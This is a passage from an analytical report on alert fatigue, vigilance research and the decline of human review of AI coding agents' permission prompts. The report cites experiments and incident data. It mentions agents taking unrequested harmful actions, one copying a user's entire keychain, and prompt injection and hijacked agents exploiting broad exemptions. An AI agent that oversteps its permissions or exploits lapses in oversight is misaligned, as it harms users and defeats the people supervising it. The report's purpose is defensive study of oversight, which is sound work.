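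Surveys give dramatic and inconsistent figures for missed alerts. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025), 92% of respondents said their organisation had had security incidents traceable to missed or uninvestigated alerts, though 44% said this happened rarely. Anton Chuvakin, who gathered many such figures for Security Boulevard (2024), called much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless". One of his examples is that 55% of security teams miss critical alerts, often every day or every week. Such surveys also leave out any misses that respondents never discovered.

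The best-known case is the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a malware-detection system that Target had recently bought for $1.6 million found the malware and raised an alarm. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because false alarms make security centres unwilling to let software take actions that could disrupt the business. Fatigue plausibly explains why nobody in Minneapolis acted, but a single case can't show how often fatigue leads analysts to ignore real alarms.

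Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring missed attacks in a working centre. They had forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the years covered by their alert data. On the day of one attack, an internal user mining cryptocurrency on the centre's machines set off one relevant alert out of 24,921. On the day of another, an intruder who had taken over an account set off 22 out of 163,878. The centre found these two attacks and five others through its network monitoring. The monitoring raised no alert about the other four attacks themselves, and the centre learned of them from account owners or other sources.

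Analysts therefore didn't miss any of the 11 attacks by ignoring a relevant alert, even though only 0.01% of alerts related to real attacks. This is better than the usual account of alert fatigue would predict. The centre's automation helped by dealing with about 45% of the alerts, which left around 13,000 a day for nine staff. The result is also biased because the records include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. They would leave out an attack if an analyst dismissed its only alert and nobody found it later.

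A controlled experiment avoids this bias because the researchers know which alarms are real. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), volunteers, mostly from a university, acted as junior analysts. The alarms were for "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. Participants decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior analyst, without being told how reliable the alarms were.

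The group with more false alarms caught 69% of the true ones on average, compared with 78% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the medians were almost the same, at 86% and 83%. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each group had only about 25 people and one group had only seven true alarms to find. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. One of its members described escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

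Precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, fell from a median of 80% to 33%. Layman and Roden suggest that people who see few real alarms find it harder to recognise false ones, but most of the drop may follow from how precision is calculated. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly, and the same accuracy produces lower precision when fewer alarms are real.

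The experiment probably understates fatigue in a real centre. It lasted under an hour, and participants faced no consequences for escalating a harmless alarm. Its false alarm share of 86% was also lower than the 94.1% noise among Intezer's AI-related alerts, and laboratory research on attention suggests that people miss more targets when these are much rarer than real alarms were in the experiment. Still, the experiment and the supercomputing centre's records both indicate that many false alarms don't automatically lead people to miss the real ones, and analysts seem to lose time first.

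Analysts who judge an alarm correctly may still be unable to explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 12 employees of a working security operations centre judged real alarms from that centre. They were correct in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions properly. This is tolerable for a single alarm, but it becomes a problem when the centre turns an analyst's decision into a permanent exemption, because later staff won't know the reason for it.

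### How a blind spot becomes permanent

Once a centre suppresses a type of alert, its analysts miss every later alert of that type, whereas an analyst who overlooks one alert may catch a similar one later. Managers often have good reasons to suppress alerts, because analysts don't have time to read them all, but suppression removes the information that would show whether the decision was right.

Many security operations centres use severity to decide which alerts to investigate. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, a marketing article about Intezer's analysis of more than 25 million alerts, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational. Traditional centres often close such alerts without investigation. Schonberg estimates that a typical organisation, with about 450,000 alerts a year, misses around 50 threats.

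These numbers are less alarming than the article suggests. If nearly 1% of incidents began with minor alerts, more than 99% began with higher-severity alerts, so severity labels direct analysts to most incidents. And if 50 threats are 1% of the total, a typical organisation has about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, or 1.1% of its alerts. That is about a hundred times the share that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks, so Intezer is probably counting much milder events. The article also defines its figure of about 1.9% for endpoints (laptops, servers and similar machines) inconsistently, once as the share of endpoint incidents that began as minor alerts and once as the share of minor endpoint alerts that were incidents.

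Schonberg argues that a centre that never investigates a type of alert never learns that some of those alerts were real, so it has no reason to change its rules. The supercomputing centre wrote new rules only after it learned from another source that an intruder had used a compromised account to mine cryptocurrency there. Its network monitoring had raised no alert. When an internal user later did the same thing, an alert caught it.

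The best evidence on what happens to exemptions comes from the history of SigmaHQ, a public repository of detection rules. Practitioners from many organisations contribute to it, and many commercial and free monitoring systems copy its rules. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) searched more than nine years of changes to the repository for exclusions, clauses that stop a rule from raising an alert in particular circumstances. For example, one rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. It raised an alert whenever Microsoft's antivirus program upgraded itself, so a contributor excluded deletions by machine accounts, as opposed to people's accounts.

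Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. About three quarters of removals happen in the first year. Adding an exclusion takes a few minutes and solves an immediate problem, but removing one requires knowing why it is there, whether the reason still holds, and what might now depend on it, and nobody is responsible for doing this. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also suggest that exclusions sustain themselves, because teams usually review a rule when it is firing, and an exclusion stops it from firing on the activity they would need to reconsider.

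Maintainers didn't seem to prioritize the exclusions that mattered most. For 84 of the 329 attack techniques in the collection, only one rule provides coverage. Exclusions on these rules lasted about as long as exclusions on rules for techniques that other rules also cover. This comparison is weaker than the rest because only 71 exclusions were on the former kind of rule, and contributors had removed eight of those exclusions, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

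Much of the accumulation is also hard to see. In 31% of cases, the contributor added a value to an existing list of exceptions, which leaves the rule's structure unchanged. One such change was a one-line edit that added a Windows program to the exceptions in a rule that detects the theft of credentials from memory.

The measurements have limits. An automatic test identified the exclusions, and when one of the researchers checked a sample of them by hand, about 83% were real. The exclusions also come from SigmaHQ rather than a security operations centre, and a company may give its own exemptions more or less attention. But anyone who copies SigmaHQ's rules also copies the exclusions, so if contributors begin to add exclusions for coding agents, even companies that have never allowed an agent on their machines could lose the same alerts.

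### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. In *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, Geraghty summarises how an organisation departs from a safe practice, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes accepted. Nobody has to intend harm, or even feel that they are breaking a rule. Each time people silence an alarm and nothing goes wrong, the next one becomes easier to silence. People at NASA trusted the booster rockets' backup seals so much that a ban on launching below 53°F softened into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

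The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied this idea to AI in an essay. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recommended it. Both were concerned about prompt injection, in which attackers hijack a model with planted instructions. Willison worried that nobody would take the danger seriously without headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. People then take each uneventful day as evidence that the precautions were unnecessary.

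In Intezer's data, for example, many developers start their agents with a setting that turns off permission prompts. The developer was doing legitimate work in every sample Fishbein examined, and these sessions were the largest source of false positives. They were also the main type of exposure. Fishbein cites a publicly documented attack in which malicious code ran freely because someone had started a coding agent with its prompts disabled. As developers come to see the setting as harmless and analysts come to see alerts about it as false, both groups are getting used to the condition that such an attack needs.

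A long run of harmless outcomes is weaker evidence than it feels. By the 3/n rule, an analyst who has investigated 1,000 alerts of one type and found no attacks can conclude only that fewer than about three in 1,000 are attacks. That may justify a low priority, but not switching the alert off if one attack could do serious damage. Once a rule is suppressed, nobody investigates its alerts, so the evidence stops accumulating. In this respect, a suppressed rule may be more dangerous than the shuttle's seals, which engineers could at least inspect after each flight.

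The comparison with NASA can also mislead. Vaughan's term applies when an organisation drifts from a standard that was right, but some of the old detection rules are no longer right. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop program set off ransomware alerts at several of Intezer's customers, and a team that changes the rule behind such an alert is correcting a mistake.

### Narrow and dangerous exemptions

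Fishbein concludes that the most valuable thing most security operations centres can do is adjust their noisiest old rules before adding new ones. This is sound advice because, when analysts can check only a fixed number of alerts, each false alarm removed lets them check another alert. In the noisiest rules that agents set off, between 77% and 99% of alerts were harmless.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also defend individual exclusions, though they criticise what happens to them collectively. The maintainer of a noisy rule usually has no authority to remove the harmless software that triggers it. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes a lot of work, and is often impossible because the log contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the severity leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule removes its coverage. An exception for one known cause takes the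 least work and keeps most of the protection.

Whether an exclusion is safe depends largely on how hard it would be for an attacker to meet its conditions and how much it covers. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran classified 5,336 excluded file paths and names by these criteria. Anyone who can run a program can choose its filename, so an exclusion for a filename alone gives almost no protection. An exclusion for a file in a protected system folder is safer, because an attacker would first need permission to write there.

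| Who can meet the condition | Covers one named file | Covers a whole folder or a broad pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any program that can choose a filename | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Only someone with privileged access | 18.4% | 13.3% |

A small remainder fell outside these groups. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would leave the 18.4% alone and begin a review with the 12.3%. However, some exclusions seem to require a file in a protected folder but check only the end of its path, so an attacker can satisfy them by creating folders with the same names in a place where any user can write.

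By this standard, one of the worst exemptions is closing every alert that has Claude or Cursor among the parent processes, which Elastic warns against. It is broad, because agents can start almost any other program, and it is easy to satisfy if the rule checks only the name. Requiring the publisher's signature would exclude impostors but not a hijacked agent, whose signature is still valid.

An exemption for agents therefore also needs to specify what the agent is doing. On Macs, for instance, Elastic saw Claude Code read its own login token from the keychain, the system's password store. This looks like credential theft but is documented behaviour. Fishbein describes an agent that needed only one token but copied the entire keychain into a temporary file, briefly exposing every stored secret. An exemption for a signed copy of Claude Code reading its own login token would remove the first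 alert and keep the second. A hijacked agent could still use the exemption, but only to read the token it already uses.

Sophos draws a similar distinction in its plan to adjust some rules for known agents and leave others alone. Elastic is more specific and suggests treating the many alerts about programs that agents start as background information, useful mainly for establishing when those programs ran and what started them. It would keep alerts prominent if they involve exposed credentials, tunnels to the internet or programs that survive a restart, even when a trusted agent is responsible. Fishbein also recommends running agents in an isolated environment, which would make their activity easier to tell apart from their users'.

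Even a precise exemption can remain after the reason for it is gone. In the scheduled-task example, the contributor wrote down why the exclusion was there, but neither the rule nor the repository specifies when to review it. An expiry date would help, because the alerts would return unless someone renewed the exemption, and the team would then see what the rule had been missing. Expiry dates matter more for agents than for most software because developers keep changing what agents do.

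Centres also need to examine rules one at a time, because exempting agents from every noisy rule at once would remove useful ones too. Several of the noisy rules in Fishbein's data were wrong about agents more than four times out of five, but only 37% of the alerts from the ClickFix rule were benign. ClickFix is a trick that persuades people to run a malicious command themselves, and the rule also fired on coding agents that developers had started without permission prompts.

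## How well do people watch for rare events?

When an organisation's exemptions don't suppress an alert, a person has to judge it, often after a long run of harmless ones. Psychologists began to study this kind of work during the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators were hunting German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, yet they missed more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

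### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth published his main results in 1948. Shalev describes the method in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white dial, one step every second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

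Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and its size varies a good deal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to just above 50%. Teichner compared 37 studies of simple visual signals in *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972) and found that nearly all of the loss occurred in the first 35 minutes or so. The loss was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light. Teichner blamed tired eyes for the larger losses with moving signals. If he was right, detection should fall less for text on a screen than for Mackworth's moving pointer.

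A break after the first half hour restored detection completely. Mackworth also had one group wait for telephone instructions while they watched. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply after an hour, when they received their only message, which just encouraged them to try harder. He told another group to be on high alert and expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone. It did so after an hour, but this made no difference to their detection. The telephone message therefore probably helped more by interrupting the watch than by encouraging the watchers.

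Feedback on performance also reduced or eliminated the decrement, according to Klein and Feltmate. A security operations centre can easily schedule breaks, but it can't give analysts complete feedback, because it doesn't know about attacks that nobody detected.

### Why a watcher misses signals

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the possible causes of a falling detection rate. Each event gives the watcher an impression of how much it resembles a signal, and the watcher reports anything above a cutoff. As with the detector in the earlier worked example, these impressions follow one bell curve for harmless events and another for signals. The distance between the curves' centers, measured in units of their spread, is the watcher's sensitivity, written d′. The cutoff reflects how willing the watcher is to say "signal".

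Detection can fall because sensitivity falls, which brings the curves closer together, or because the cutoff rises. Attention can also lapse altogether, so the watcher forms no impression of the event. The table starts with a watcher whose curves are 3 units apart, with the cutoff halfway between them, and shows three changes that each lower the hit rate to 69%.

| Watcher | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
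| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 93% | 7% |
| Cutoff rises by 1 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity falls from 3 to 2 | 69% | 7% |
| Attention lapses on about a quarter of events | 69% | 5% |

These watchers can't be told apart by counting missed signals alone, but they need different help. A watcher whose cutoff has risen can still tell signals from harmless events. Explaining how much harm a miss does might persuade this person to report doubtful cases again, and the false alarm rate would return to 7%. The same approach would work badly for the watcher with reduced sensitivity, who could return to a 93% hit rate only by flagging 31% of harmless events. That watcher needs clearer signals or a slower pace. Breaks and interruptions are better suited to lapses.

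A high cutoff is sometimes the right choice. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the standard formula for the best one:

β = (share of harmless events ÷ share of signals) × (value of a correct dismissal + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Here β is the strength of evidence the watcher should require, measured as how many times more likely a signal is than a harmless event to produce the impression. Suppose 1% of events are signals and the two kinds of error matter equally. Then β is 99, and the best cutoff on the curves in the table is about 3.03. This cutoff minimizes errors but misses 51% of the signals. If finding a signal matters 99 times as much as correctly dismissing a harmless event, β falls to 1 and the best cutoff is again halfway between the curves. Someone who misses half of all attacks may therefore be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about how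 much a miss matters.

Watchers also adjust their cutoff as they learn how common signals are. Craig (1978), as described by Klein and Feltmate, analyzed 30 published studies and found that people tend to report signals too often at first, then cut back until their reports roughly match the true number of signals. Training can contribute to this drop because it usually includes many more signals than the job does. Gawron notes that training with fewer signals reduced the decrement in new operators. But the National Academies chapter cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more of them. Both findings can be true if people trained with frequent signals start at a higher detection rate and then decline more, so a smaller decrement doesn't necessarily mean better detection.

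The adjustment can also go too far. In what Gawron calls the vicious circle hypothesis, watchers estimate how common signals are from how often they report one. A cautious watcher misses the weaker signals, underestimates how common signals are, and becomes even more cautious. Security analysts can make the same error, since many of the attacks they know about are ones they or their colleagues confirmed.

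### Does sensitivity really fall?

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the cutoff rises and Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that sensitivity falls. Parasuraman (1979) reconciled many of the results by showing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard, for example to notice that a tone was slightly louder than usual. See and colleagues (1995) examined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

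Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of these losses were measurement artefacts. A rising cutoff should reduce both hits and false alarms. But in many modern experiments, the task is so easy that people make hardly any false alarms, so only the hit rate can fall, which the standard calculation treats as a loss of sensitivity. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and included some lures, which were words for animals without four legs. When they analysed only the targets and lures, the cutoff rose but sensitivity didn't fall.

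Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artificial, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature and were wrong to reject sensitivity losses entirely. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a better method. They varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength, which let them estimate sensitivity, cutoff and lapses separately. In their data, sensitivity fell, the cutoff rose and lapses became more common. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies with the same method found robust evidence only for the changes in cutoff and lapses. On current evidence, watchers mostly keep their ability to recognise a signal but report it less readily and are more often inattentive.

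Most of this research used lights, tones and shapes, whereas a security analyst has to interpret what an alert means. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to that kind of judgement. They told online participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers representing activity on four servers. Normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above it, but individual readings varied so much that participants had to estimate the average of all four. One display in five showed malicious activity, and the session lasted 12 minutes.

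Among the 180 people whose data Gyles and colleagues analysed, hit and false alarm rates changed by about one percentage point or less between the first four minutes and the last four. Their statistical model suggests that lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of displays and that people who lapsed became less likely to guess "malicious". But participants also became slightly better at estimating the average, which offset part of the loss. The participants' cutoff stayed the same, perhaps because 500 is an easy number to remember, but an analyst deciding whether an agent's command fits its task has no such number.

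Twelve minutes is also short, and an attack rate of 20% is far above anything a security team would see. Gyles and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Claypoole and colleagues (2019), in which people judged pairs of digits. At most 2% of events were signals, and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The rarity of the signals is a plausible reason for the contrast, though the tasks differed in other ways too.

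### The prevalence effect

Rarity can cause misses even when people haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial images of baggage and varied the share of images that contained a target. Reducing that share from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate about fourfold. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this result as the standard example of the prevalence effect. The last column of the table applies the 2005 study's miss rates to 1,000 bags.

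| Bags with a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 bags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When targets become rarer because there are far fewer of them, screeners miss fewer in total, even if they become less likely to spot each one. An airport that persuades passengers to leave their weapons at home is therefore safer. But screeners miss more targets when harmless cases multiply and the number of targets stays the same. On average, they would miss 0.7 of ten targets among 20 bags, but three of the same ten among 1,000 bags. AI agents affect security work mainly in this second way, by adding harmless activity without removing any attacks.

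The prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are, while the vigilance decrement depends on how long someone has been watching. A break can reverse the decrement, but it doesn't make attacks any less rare. The two effects can also combine. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people monitored a display in blocks of just under two minutes, with either 16 targets or two in each block. In the first block, they missed 29% of the frequent targets and 40% of the rare ones. Misses of frequent targets then fell to about 17%, presumably with practice, while misses of rare targets rose to 76% by the final block. The rare-target figure for any single block is imprecise because it is based on only two targets per block, but the trends clearly went in opposite directions.

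People can miss most targets of a kind that hardly ever appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any one sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, even if agents misbehave fairly often, a reviewer may almost never see a particular form of misbehaviour, such as copying a password store.

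People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. They become more reluctant to report a target, and they search less thoroughly. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people disengage more often when targets are rare. Some misses are just hasty key presses. As with the vigilance decrement, the remedy depends on the mechanism. Encouraging people to report doubtful cases won't help with an object they never looked at.

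Sawyer and Hancock (2018) looked for the effect in computer security. In *Hacking the Human*, participants did a simulated clerical job that involved handling 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (three, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% condition, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. Because each person in the 1% condition received only three attacks, the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people get worse at catching the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them.

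People can't easily correct the problem by trying harder. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says that we have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Of these, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Test injection, which places known cases in a reviewer's stream, builds on a similar idea.

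### Automation complacency

So far the watcher has had to examine every event directly, but often software does the work and a person only checks that it is working. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less carefully than its risks warrant. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

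In one of the central experiments, from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out two simulated flying tasks by hand while also watching for engine faults missed by monitoring software. When the software's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. People whose only job was to monitor the engines had little difficulty. The volunteers could evidently see the failures, but those with steady automation focused on the other tasks.

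Complacency is hard to train away because it is reasonable to give more attention to the tasks that seem to need it. For the same reason, better software can make supervision worse. It fails less often, so its users have less reason to check it, and the prevalence effect makes them more likely to miss the failures that do occur. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, expect this to happen with AI systems in medicine and industry, where people increasingly supervise software instead of looking for problems themselves. They also warn that in a team, each member may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a failure.

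More reliable software may still be safer overall, just as screeners miss few weapons in total when few bags contain them. Software that fails in 1% of cases, with a supervisor who catches half the failures, leaves five uncaught per 1,000 cases. Software that fails in 10% of cases leaves 20, even if the supervisor catches 80%. But this comparison assumes that the failures are accidents of similar severity. An attacker who can choose when an agent fails and what it does benefits from the supervisor's inattention, however rarely the agent fails by accident.

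A developer who does other work while a coding agent runs is in much the same position as the volunteers with the flying tasks, and may look at the agent only when it asks for permission. Experiments on people who review AI agents test for the same decline.

### Getting used to warnings

A permission request interrupts the user, so nobody has to keep watch for it. Its weakness is habituation, a declining response to something that happens repeatedly. People can become habituated to a warning even if they are rested, have just started work, and answered the previous one correctly.

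For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed people computer security warnings over a five-day working week while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention declined over the week, though it partly recovered between days. Changing the warnings' appearance substantially reduced the decline. In a separate three-week experiment, people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their own phones. They became much less likely to heed the warnings, but those whose warnings kept changing in appearance remained more careful. Changing the appearance doesn't help users identify which requests are dangerous, though, so it may restore attention without improving judgement.

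Habituation doesn't seem to make every warning useless. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The difference probably reflects the warnings' design and how often people had seen each kind turn out to be harmless. If agents ask permission for many routine commands, people may click through those requests as they did the connection warnings.

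### Do the results apply to professionals?

Most of the evidence suggests that the prevalence effect also occurs in professionals, who usually have more practice and more at stake than laboratory volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and others that found drivers were less likely to notice hazards when hazards became rare. Wolfe estimates that about half of the breast cancers missed in screening might be missed because cancer is so rare among the women screened.

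There is also evidence of a vigilance decrement in the workplace. Sharpe and colleagues cite a review of research on military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and aquatic safety roles, which found declines within five to 15 minutes. Among lifeguards, experience affected the size of the decline but didn't eliminate it. Sharpe and colleagues go too far in inferring that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance, because their measure, partial eta squared, leaves out some other sources of variation, such as stable differences between people.

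Other results suggest that complex work partly protects people from the decrement. The National Academies chapter describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between six and 36 sources at once, sometimes for several hours. The decrement was small or absent, although participants missed many signals throughout. But another experiment found a larger and faster decrement when people watched three displays instead of one. Practice may also help, since Fisk and Schneider (1981) found no decrement on targets that people had learned to recognise almost automatically over several hundred practice trials.

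Some studies don't find the prevalence effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was too easy. Layman and Roden's alarm experiment also found no clear effect, but even when real alarms were rarer, they were still far more common than the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe and colleagues found the highest miss rate.

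How well vigilance findings carry over also depends on whether the signal stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Alerts in a queue and permission requests also wait for an answer, so someone whose attention lapses briefly can still read them afterwards. Mackworth's results probably apply more directly to someone watching an agent's commands scroll past. For analysts who work through a queue, the rarity of real attacks is likely to be a bigger problem than the length of the shift. Varied work may keep them alert, but it doesn't change how rarely an alert is real.

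## Do people who review AI agents grow less careful?

People who approve an AI agent's actions seem to become less careful as they handle more requests, though this may partly be a sensible response to agents that seldom do harm. The largest experiment on the question is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

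Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic tried the same commands in auto mode, where an automated classifier decides whether each action may go ahead, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases it allowed a command that the tester had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
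| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so apparently the commands that were hard for the classifier to catch were also hard for people.

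Testers also did worse later in their sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command, or how many testers saw it late. If the timing wasn't random, the late group may have included more people who click through prompts quickly, since they would reach 50 sooner. But the decline fits what Vance and colleagues found with ordinary security warnings, and 50 prompts is not many, since Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

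### How much the experiment proves

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers are probably more careful with their own machines. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and it's hard to say which effect was larger.

Anthropic reports how often testers refused dangerous commands but not how often they refused harmless ones, so it is unclear whether testers read the dangerous commands and hesitated to refuse them, or never read them. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and most prompts are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were refusing a clearly dangerous command scarcely more often than any other, which would suggest that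 they had stopped reading.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to make manual review look bad. It had also built the classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions, which are a natural choice for a test of "clearly dangerous" commands. A different set of commands might have narrowed the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but only a very unusual set would have closed it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

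Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

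People can do much better than the testers when harmful actions are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of the seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The prevalence effect probably explains some of the difference, since more than a third of the actions overreached. The tasks were also everyday ones, such as email and travel, which are easier to judge than shell commands.

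Yan's study also suggests that fewer prompts alone would not restore care. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they let through about 60% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly approved what the agent asked for.

### What developers do with their own agents

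Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. In Anthropic's comparison, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do read and object to some of what the agent shows them. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with, and a rejection may only mean that they want the work done differently. The comparison also doesn't establish how many commands users should reject.

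Many users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

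Developers' accounts are mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee said that answering a prompt every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

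If developers save their attention for risky requests, a decline in their average care might do little harm. But self-reports are poor evidence that they do this. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which 86% of people approved a dangerous one.

Careful reading also has limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched prompts off, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the request; a few reports fall into both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Reviewers who learn that they can't judge such prompts have less reason to read the next one.

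### Approving an agent's code

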